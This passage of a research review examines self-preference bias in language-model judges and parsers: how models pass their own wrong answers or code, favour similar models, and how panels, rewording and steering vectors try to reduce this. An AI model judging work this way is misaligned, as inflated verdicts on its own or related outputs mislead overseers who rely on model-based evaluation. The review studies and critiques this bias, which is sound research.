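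A substitute that answered 48 also can't show whether the judge picks 41 because it wrote that answer or because it still rates 41 as correct, in which case it would pick 41 whoever wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues checked both problems in an appendix. One check used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table shows the average difference, in points, across MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ for five of the 11 judges.

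| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.5 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | +3.2 |

The paper concludes that the choice of substitutes doesn't matter and that only two judges' results change sign, but its table shows four of the 11 changing sign under at least one of the checks. The averages for the main method are also hard to reconcile with the main results, where Gemma 2 27B's results are slightly positive on all three benchmarks.

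The differences for the three large judges at the top of the table are positive in every check, which is the study's best evidence of real self-preference. When both sides have the same wrong answer, all three differences are more than three times their standard error, so a preference for a particular answer can't explain them. When the two closest models are the substitutes, only Qwen 2.5 72B's difference is more than twice its standard error. Some of the apparent self-preference in large models may therefore come from weak substitutes, although this check is the noisiest for these judges.

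The substitutes include models from the judge's own family. If the judge favoured its whole family, the subtraction would hide part of its self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without those models, and the results hardly changed.

The model-made reference labels are a weaker point. Pairs of neutral judges agreed with a kappa of only 0.60 to 0.68, so the panel must sometimes have preferred the worse response. In those cases, a judge that preferred its own response was right, but the test still counts this as unearned credit. The same errors can also raise the vote for the substitutes, so the difference is more reliable than the uncorrected rate. Still, 11 of the 14 results on AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness remained significant, compared with 17 of 36 on tasks with an answer key or test programs. The open-ended tasks usually had far more items, which makes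 a small bias easier to detect, but on these tasks nobody can be sure that the judge's response was worse. Human labels on a sample would help to settle that.

### Estimating the bias from pooled scores

Instead of matching individual responses, Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted one regression to all the scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's responses, and three trained people scored every response with the same guidelines. The regression predicts the score that judge *j* gives to a response:

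$$\tilde S=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,[\text{own}]+\lambda_j\,[\text{same family}]+\eta_d+\varepsilon$$

Here *S* is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge follows the human scores. Each bracket equals 1 when the description inside it applies and 0 otherwise. $\gamma_j$ is self-preference and $\lambda_j$ is family preference. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness, and random error. In the paper's illustration, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25. If two responses both deserve 0.5, the judge gives the other model's response 0.40 and its own 0.65.

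Both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-preference. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower than the human scores would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families.

This design uses all the data and separates leniency from favouritism, but it depends on accurate human scores. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). Noise in the human scores makes the slope $\beta_j$ too small, so differences in quality can appear as bias. Suppose a judge's responses are 0.4 points better than average and the judge scores them accurately. If noise halves the slope, only 0.2 points are attributed to quality and the other 0.2 appear as self-preference.

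This error would push the estimates up for strong models and down for weak ones. The actual estimates roughly follow that pattern, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the high end and Llama 3 8B at the low end. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, also favoured itself, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

The regression also has no term for a writer that every judge overrates. If all nine models rated GPT-4o's style higher than people did, GPT-4o would seem to favour itself even if it overrated its answers no more than the other judges did. Replacing the human scores with a third-party model's, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did in a robustness check, should reduce this problem if that model also overrates the style. The second confound remains too, because the regression gives each judge a single slope for all questions and so can't show whether the judge was worse on the questions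 it failed.

### Near-equal responses

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the need for human scores by comparing responses of almost equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each response out of 10 in steps of 0.25, and two responses counted as equal if their average scores were within one step. Each of the 20 then judged pairs in both orders, and a vote counted only if the judge picked the same response both times.

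Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response in 74.1% of these pairs. For the baseline, Yang and colleagues used pairs that contained none of the judge's own responses and named one response in each pair as the target. LongCat picked the target 43.4% of the time. The researchers take the difference, 30.7 points, as its self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, picking its own response 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, and nine did the opposite.

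The baseline measures only how often the judge is consistent, so it can't remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The target is equally likely to be either response in a pair, so the judge will pick it in half of its consistent choices, on average, whatever style the judge prefers. LongCat's baseline of 43.4% therefore means that it is consistent on about 87% of pairs.

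If every judge likes LongCat's style, LongCat will appear to favour itself even if it likes its own responses no more than the other judges do. A better comparison would be how often the other 19 judges picked LongCat's responses over equally good ones, which could be calculated from their verdicts on the baseline pairs.

The equal-quality labels are reasonable but imperfect. The two scoring models' rankings of the responses had a correlation of 0.66, and three human experts' groupings agreed with the labels on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

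To check competence, each judge picked the better item in each of 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. GLM-4.5-Air was right 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But its baseline of 41.5% implies it was consistent in about 83% of near-equal pairs. A judge that guesses would seldom be that consistent, so a mistake in reading its verdicts could explain the low score. The judges had to reply with a single letter. The paper treats GLM's result as incompetence but doesn't report how many replies failed to parse.

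### Scores for image captions

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied models that can read images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored every caption, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without. This crossed design produced 1.3 million scores.

The researchers averaged the scores for each combination of judge and writer, then standardised the averages twice. The first step puts strict and lenient judges on one scale. The second puts strong and weak writers on one scale, an adjustment that the regression and the near-equal pairs lack. The result for a model's own captions is how many standard deviations its score is above the other judges' scores for the same captions.

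Each of the 12 models scored its own captions higher, on average, than the other judges did, both with and without the human captions. If each result were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 times. With the human captions, InternVL2.5 8B had the highest self-preference score (3.02), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.64). GPT-4o (0.55) and Qwen2.5-VL 7B (0.49) had low scores.

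These numbers measure how much a judge stands out, not how many points it adds. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3. A model could get close to that by adding very little to its own score if the other judges agreed closely. One unusual judge can also distort the result. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions very low scores, and leaving LLaVA-1.5 out raises Qwen's value from 0.49 to 0.93.

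The design doesn't remove the second confound either. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's caption described stacked wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Most judges marked it down, but Gemini gave it the maximum score. Gemini may have favoured its own caption, or it may have misread the photograph in the same way twice. A substitute test would need another model's caption with the same invented beekeeper.

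### One judge, opposite results

Some judges appear in more than one of these studies, and the results don't always agree.

| Judge | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +23.3 points on MMLU (substitute test) | −15.1 points on AlpacaEval (near-equal pairs) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.8 points on AlpacaEval (substitute test) | −6.0 points on AlpacaEval (near-equal pairs) |
| GPT-4o | Positive on text (regression) | Among the lowest of 12 on image captions (standardised scores) |

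For Llama 3.3 70B, the task probably affects the result as much as the method does. Its difference of 23.3 points on MMLU was the largest of any judge, but the same test gave −3.8 on MATH500 and +9.0 on MBPP+. The substitute test also covers only questions where the judge's response was worse. A model might favor its own wrong answers on factual questions and still prefer other models' style when both responses are good.

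Llama 3.1 8B is a cleaner comparison, since both results come from AlpacaEval prompts. The counting rule could explain the difference between them. In Yang and colleagues' study, this judge's baseline was 8%, so it changed its verdict with the order of the responses in about 84% of pairs, which count as votes for neither side. The substitute test averages probabilities over both orders, so it can detect a slight preference for the judge's own response that is too weak to overcome the effect of position.

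The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because GPT-4o was judging different things in each. The studies also compare GPT-4o's scores with different baselines, human scores in the regression and the scores of 11 other models in Koyama and colleagues' study. If those models also overrate GPT-4o's captions, the second comparison won't reveal GPT-4o's self-preference, even if it is strong.

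## Self-preference when the verdict is yes or no

The yes/no verdict is the judging task closest to answer parsing, because a parser never has to choose between two responses or rate one on a scale. In the main study of self-preference in such verdicts, Pombal and colleagues took 12 models from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5) and had each one judge the output of all 12.

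A program supplied the ground truth on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The researchers also took 177 programming problems with 5,685 hidden tests from LiveCodeBench and turned each test into a yes/no question about whether the code passes it.

### False passes on a model's own output

The study counts a false pass whenever a judge accepts a response that fails the criterion. If $f_{\text{own}}$ is the judge's false pass rate on its own failures, and $f_g$ is its rate on the failures of model *g*, the self-preference ratio is

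$$R=\frac{f_{\text{own}}}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{g\in S} f_g}$$

where *S* is the set of models outside the judge's family. Suppose a judge's own responses fail 40 criteria and it passes 12 of them, a rate of 30%. One unrelated model fails 100 criteria and the judge passes 10 (10%), and another fails 20 and the judge passes 6 (30%). The average of those two rates is 20%, so the ratio is 1.5. Pooling the unrelated failures would give 16 out of 120 and a ratio of 2.25, because the weaker model would dominate the comparison.

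On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant, Gemma 3 27B's (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B's (1.30). GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it failed only 32 criteria and, as judge, marked 7 of those as passed, so its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The results suggest a small bias but don't establish one for most judges.

A ratio near 1 can also come from a judge that accepts almost everything. Gemma 3 4B passed 141 of its own 143 failures and 96% of other models' failures. Passing all 143 would have raised its ratio only to 1.04, so the reported 1.03 is almost no evidence of whether it favours itself.

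### Why the most accurate judge has the largest ratio

Strict judges have the opposite problem, because a small denominator inflates their ratios. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of tests, more than any other judge, and had a ratio of 20.15. It wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code failed (38%), but only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' code failed. If that 1.9% had been 2.9%, the ratio would have dropped from 20 to 13.

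To convert a ratio into score points, multiply the difference between the two false pass rates by the share of tests that the model fails:

$$\text{extra points}=100\,(1-a)\,(f_{\text{own}}-f_{\text{other}})$$

Here *a* is the model's true pass rate and $f_{\text{other}}$ is the denominator of the ratio. The last column below applies this formula to Pombal and colleagues' published rates.

| Judge | Accuracy as judge | Tests its code fails | False passes, own | False passes, unrelated | Ratio | Extra points |
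|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 5.8% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 10.0% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 15.2% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 32.7% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 5.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 36.3% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 16.6% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

GPT-5's ratio is 15 times Llama 4 Maverick's, but its extra credit is less than a third as large. GPT-5 fails so few tests that even a 38% false pass rate adds little to its score. An extra two points can still decide a close ranking, but a ratio of 20 makes the effect sound far bigger. The formula leaves out correct code that a judge wrongly rejects, so the net effect on a score could be larger or smaller.

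The ratio's published interval, 16.6 to 24.6, is too narrow because it is calculated as if every test were independent. Each problem has about 32 tests, so GPT-5's 337 failures could come from a few dozen programs or fewer, and a judge that misreads one program will probably misjudge many of its tests.

The small denominator may also explain why two papers disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on IFEval, where turning up Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning raised its accuracy from 84% to 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. Both findings can be true, because if reasoning removes some of a judge's false passes on its own work and a larger share of those on other models' work, the bias in points can shrink while the ratio grows.

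### Medical answers without a program to check them

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,600 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are matters of opinion, such as whether the tone is suitable. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models, one from each family, as the reference. For each model, they measured how far each judge's score was from the reference score, then subtracted that judge's average deviation over all 12 models to cancel out its general leniency.

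In Pombal and colleagues' results, seven judges overrated themselves and five underrated themselves, with a median overrating of about half a point on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points and GPT-5 by 4.6. These results are more mixed than the clear pattern of judges favouring themselves that Pombal and colleagues describe.

Gemma 3 4B's ratio on this benchmark was only 1.16, against 1.54 for GPT-5, so here too the judge with the smaller ratio had the larger distortion. Some of the 10.9 points Gemma 3 4B added to its own score probably come from poor judging, which compresses scores, raising those of weak models and lowering those of strong ones. Gemma 3 4B did score GPT-5, the strongest model, 12.5 points too low. But compression can't explain most of the bonus, because Gemma 3 4B raised the scores of the two Llama models, which were weaker than itself, by at most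 1.6 points. It raised the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, which looks like family preference. Four Llama and Qwen judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points, so perhaps 6 to 8 of the 10.9 points are specific to its judging of itself.

The same comparison reduces GPT-5's bonus. The two Claude judges also rated GPT-5 above the reference, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so only about three points of the bonus are unique to GPT-5's own judging.

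The reference could hide some self-preference because every family votes on it, including the judge's own. When the researchers excluded the judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. The other judges' ratios changed little.

Self-preference was strongest on subjective topics. In a statistical model of the false passes, a judge's odds of favouring itself were an estimated 6.5 times as high on criteria about communication as on criteria with no topic label, although the interval runs from 1.1 to 38. For emergency referrals, the odds were 2.2 times as high. Parsing is at the objective end of this range, since the wording of a final answer leaves little to opinion.

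### Missing the same mistake twice

As in pairwise comparisons, a judge that passes its own wrong answer may just be repeating its mistake. Suppose a judge answers each question itself, accepts any response that agrees with its answer, and repeats its own mistakes 90% of the time. It then passes 90% of its own wrong answers. If other models make the same mistake in 15% of their wrong answers, it passes 15% of those. The judge passes its own wrong answers at six times the rate of other models' wrong answers, even though it doesn't consider who wrote them.

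A strong model's remaining bugs are likely to be subtle, so any judge would miss more of them. Pombal and colleagues tested whether this explains the high ratios. They grouped LiveCodeBench programs by how accurately the 12 judges assessed them, then compared programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of the four main groups, and in the easiest it had no false passes on its own code. GPT-oss-120B's result is less stable. Its ratio was 5.97 overall but ranged from 1.1 to 8.4 across the groups with enough data to be meaningful.

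A second check, closer to the substitute-answer control used for pairwise judging, keeps only the tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model failed. Because GPT-5 failed these tests itself, it should be at the same disadvantage when judging either program.

| Comparison model | Ratio, all failures | Ratio, tests both failed | 95% interval | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.5 | 7.1 | 3.9 to 23.5 | 221 |
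| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.1 to 12.8 | 209 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 19.1 | 12.3 | 6.5 to 39.0 | 247 |

GPT-5 therefore passed far more of its own failures than the other models' failures, even on tests it could not pass itself. This is good evidence that the difficulty of the problems for GPT-5 doesn't fully explain the gap. It doesn't establish a preference, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when it wrote its code, it may repeat the misunderstanding when it judges, while another model's program may contain a more visible bug. A stricter comparison would use programs with the same bug, as the strictest version of the substitute-answer control used models that had given the same wrong answer.

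The verdicts within the GPT family also suggest that GPT-5's bugs may be harder to find, or that GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B may overlook the same things. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 8.95 for GPT-5's failures and 5.97 for its own. A model that favoured text it recognised as its own should not favour another model's text more.

Results from a committee of models support the first explanation. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B by majority vote, then calculated the committee's ratio for each member's output.

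| Output by | LiveCodeBench, own verdict | LiveCodeBench, committee | IFEval, own verdict | IFEval, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On LiveCodeBench, the committee lowered the ratio for four of its five members by a statistically significant amount. None of the changes on IFEval were significant. GPT-5 has only one vote in five, so the committee can pass a failing GPT-5 program only if at least two other models also accept it. The remaining ratio of 4.18 must therefore be due in large part to errors that several models miss. On tests that all 12 models' code failed, where every acceptance is a mistake, the five judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict,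 which also indicates shared errors.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that committees reduce self-preference mainly by including accurate judges, but their regression doesn't support this. Across 2,497 possible committees, it predicts the average of the members' separate ratios, not the ratio of their joint vote. More accurate members also have higher ratios in the regression, an effect the small denominator would produce.

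In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar crossed test on questions about medical images. Six models gave 122,364 verdicts on their own and one another's wrong answers across five datasets, without seeing a reference answer or the name of the model that wrote the answer. The analysis allowed for each judge's overall leniency, its leniency on particular questions, and how easy each model's errors were to accept. All six models still accepted their own wrong answers more readily, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had an odds ratio of 3.2, which means that a judge that would accept 60% of comparable errors by others would accept 83% of its own.

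Jin and colleagues then used 1,200 answers, half of them right, to test whether this was general self-preference. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right ones. The researchers argue that general self-preference can't explain the whole effect, because the gap is larger for wrong answers. The difference between the two gaps is 7.1 points, with an interval of 2.2 to 12.0, and much of it comes from one model, Gemma 4.

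A model that favours its own right answers needn't be showing self-preference either. If it works out the question again, it will tend to agree with its earlier answer, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues have direct evidence of this. They had models retry 1,503 questions the models had answered wrongly, with the earlier answers hidden. The new answer was right only 8% of the time, and in 76% of cases it repeated the original error or was compatible with it.

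### Models that err alike

If judges accept the mistakes they would make themselves, they should also be lenient with other models that make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 models, measuring similarity on multiple-choice questions with a version of Cohen's kappa ($\kappa_p$).

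The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the same chance for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For example, two models might each give the right option an average probability of 80% on questions with five options. If they were unrelated, they would agree on the right option 64% of the time and on the same wrong one 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4), so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.65. If they actually agree 79% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. Two models that pick different wrong options count as disagreeing, a distinction that simpler measures of shared errors miss.

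The models then answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions in free text, and the judges marked each answer right or wrong without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for it. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen 2.5 7B had scored 41%.

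The adjustment uses multiple-choice accuracy, while the judges marked free-text answers. A model can do relatively better in one format than the other, so part of the remaining correlation may reflect the real quality of the answers. But the correlation held for all nine judges and extends well beyond a judge's own model family.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern on tasks with checkable answers, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solution text was more similar to their own, even in the 108 pairings of models from different families. Models that solved more problems also tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families. Difficulty could partly explain the increase, since a strong model's few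 wrong answers are to the hardest problems, but it explains the decrease less easily.

Choosing a judge from another company may therefore offer less protection than it seems to. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Training data can also connect models that look unrelated. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges that assess a "student", a model trained on data the judge had generated. The judges favoured their students, most of all when the student was small, and the bias was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. Pombal and colleagues' ratio could also be too low if any of the supposedly unrelated models had learned from a judge's output, because the judge might pass more of their failures, which would raise the denominator.

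### When the judge sees the reference answer

Most of these verdicts require the judge to work something out, such as how a program behaves or what a scan shows. A model that compares an extracted answer with a reference answer has much less to work out, so its mistaken beliefs should affect its verdicts less.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on this task. Ho and colleagues used four sets of reading questions with short answers, such as a name or a number. The judges saw the question, the passage, the reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Four of the judges had also answered the questions. Ho and colleagues counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all or most of the other six judges rejected it. The percentages are shares of the answers that did not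 match the reference word for word.

| Model judging its own answers | All six others reject | At least five reject | At least four reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.6% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

They conclude that there is no self-preference on this task, apart from a small amount in Llama 3.1 8B. The measure can overstate self-preference because it doesn't subtract general leniency, and Llama 3.1 8B may accept other models' wrong answers just as often. It can also miss favouritism, because one lenient judge among the six is enough to remove a case from the strictest count, and the six include other models from the same family as the one being tested. Many of the answers in the denominator were correct but worded differently, so the rates among wrong answers alone would be higher.

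The published scores make it possible to separate family preference from general leniency. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both judged answers by two older Llama models and two older Qwen models. The Llama judge was more lenient overall, but if each judge favoured its own family, the gap between their scores should be wider on Llama answers than on Qwen answers. On the Quoref and DROP datasets, the opposite is true: the gap averages 2.8 points for Llama answers and 4.3 for Qwen answers. Answers that matched the reference exactly were scored automatically, and the Llama models had more of these, which narrows the gap on their answers. Counting only the answers that the judges read, the gaps are 4.7 and 5.6 points, still with no sign of family preference. With so few comparisons, a bias of about a point could go unnoticed.

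If a model that matches answers to a reference did favour its own, the bias would be most likely to appear when the answers are loosely worded. Qwen 2.5 72B's verdicts had a correlation of 0.90 with human verdicts on numbers but only 0.35 on occupations, where an answer might list five jobs and the reference only one. The occupation figure comes from just 72 answers.

There is even less evidence on pure extraction, where the parser sees no reference answer and only reports what the response concluded. There appears to be no published experiment in which several models extract answers from one another's responses and people check the readings separately for each pair of models. The closest is the crossed comparison of regenerators described earlier. It showed no general self-preference, but the individual readings were not checked, so the evidence for or against self-preference in extraction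 is indirect.

The human comparisons limit how large the effect is likely to be. When prompts fixed the form of the answer, trained extractors could have turned no more than about 3% of wrong answers into right ones. If a parser turned 3% of its own wrong answers into right ones but none of other models' wrong answers, it would gain 1.2 points at 60% accuracy and 0.3 points at 90%. The effect could be larger for free-form reasoning, where the extractors made more errors. None of the tested models was also the parser, so the error rate could be higher still when a model reads its own reasoning.

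## Remedies that have been tried, and how to test a pipeline

The simplest protection against self-preference is never to let a tested model parse its own answers, as *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* recommends for judges. But the parser can still favor models from its own family, and an evaluator who tests all the leading models may have no unrelated one left to use. Researchers have therefore also tried pooling several judges, disguising who wrote a response, and changing how the judge decides. Most of these trials involved judges that assess quality. Most also had no control for judging error, so their results can't show whether a remedy reduced self-preference or changed the judge's verdicts in general.

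### Panels of judges from several families

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues replaced one large judge with three small ones from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. For questions with short answers, each judge compared the response with a reference answer, and the majority verdict was used. This is answer matching, so it is closer to parsing than most work on judges.

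The panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did on all three datasets in the main comparison, with kappas of 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 against 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. But Haiku alone reached 0.749, 0.894 and 0.873, so most of the gain came from replacing GPT-4 and little from voting. At 2024 prices, running all three small models cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4 Turbo, though the panel still needs three calls instead of the single call Haiku needs alone.

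Verga and colleagues also compared the accuracy each judge assigned to each tested model with the accuracy people assigned. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 alone. On one dataset, Bamboogle, a model's score exceeded the human score by the most when the model judged itself. This is some evidence of self-preference in answer matching, but the comparison doesn't control for judging error. The lack of a control is less serious here if the judge relies on the reference answer it is given.

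Voting can greatly reduce a bias if the judges make independent mistakes. Suppose two outside judges each credit 5% of a model's wrong answers, and the model itself, acting as the third judge, credits 12% of them, which is a bias of 7 points. If their mistakes are independent, the majority credits 1.4%. It would credit 0.7% if all three rates were 5%, so voting cuts the bias to 0.7 points.

In practice, judges share many mistakes. A common estimate of how many independent votes *n* judges supply is

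$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports about two effective votes from nine judges in seven families, and the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member on any dataset. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes from 32 judges.

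Choosing judges from different families helps modestly. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data and found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, three judges from one family count as 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families count as 1.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

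It may help more to choose judges that make different errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with weaker but less similar ones. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

Their main tasks concern whether one sentence follows from another, which people often disagree about, so these vote counts may not apply to parsing. Parsers make far fewer errors, but the remaining ones probably occur mostly in muddled responses, where several parsers could fail together. Pombal and colleagues' committee had a similar limit, because it reduced GPT-5's high ratio on programming tests but not to 1.

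### Rewording responses to hide the author

In the main experiment of *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. An outside model then replaced two words in the judge's own reason with synonyms.

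This small change made judges more accurate when their own answer was wrong. The table gives the results for four judges added as a further check.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong, before | After | Recognises its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
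| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The changes also fit the recognition explanation poorly. Mistral Small gained the most accuracy, but it had hardly ever recognised its own answers, so the new words had little recognition to prevent.

Thirty annotators made 2,500 blind comparisons of original and reworded answers and found no difference in quality. When the researchers also reworded the judge's correct answers, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. The method needs an extra model call for each response.

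More thorough rewording had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer to give both answers the same style, it favoured its own wrong answers more than before. The researchers suggest that, with style removed, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. If so, disguising the author can't help when the judge makes the same mistake again while judging.

Roytburg and colleagues later applied their substitute-answer control to three judges on the same set of questions, without rewording:

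| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Difference from substitutes' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

Two of the three therefore had no overall self-preference that rewording could remove. Synonyms may still have made them more accurate for some other reason.

In the original study's partial control, judges that had written neither answer also read the reworded pairs, and their verdicts changed less. A loss of quality is therefore an unlikely explanation. But an outside judge may have known the correct answer, which would make its verdict harder to change. A better trial would also reword the substitutes' wrong answers, then check whether votes for the judge's own wrong answers fall more than votes for the substitutes' wrong answers.

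Rewording a response is riskier before parsing than before judging, because it can change the answer the parser is supposed to report. The researchers faced a similar risk when they restyled computer programs, so they ran the original and restyled versions on the same tests and discarded the 2% whose output differed. Prose can't be checked automatically this way. An evaluator could leave the final sentence unchanged to protect the answer, but the parser often relies on that sentence.

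### Changing how the judge decides

A more direct approach alters the judge's activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it reads. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, added a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B while it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They built one kind of vector from averages:

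$$v=\overline{h}_{\text{unbiased}}-\overline{h}_{\text{biased}}$$

where each $\overline{h}$ is the layer's average activation over examples with unbiased or biased verdicts. They found the other kind by optimisation, adjusting the vector until the judge was more likely to give the desired verdict. Three outside models decided by majority which summary was better.

In the best-known result, the vectors reversed up to 97% of the judge's unjustified votes for itself. The table also shows what happened to its correct votes. The last column gives the net change in correct verdicts, assuming for simplicity that there were 100 votes of each kind.

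| Method | Unjustified self-votes reversed | Justified self-votes reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | −13 |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 0 |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% | −16 |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% | −138 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% | +30 |

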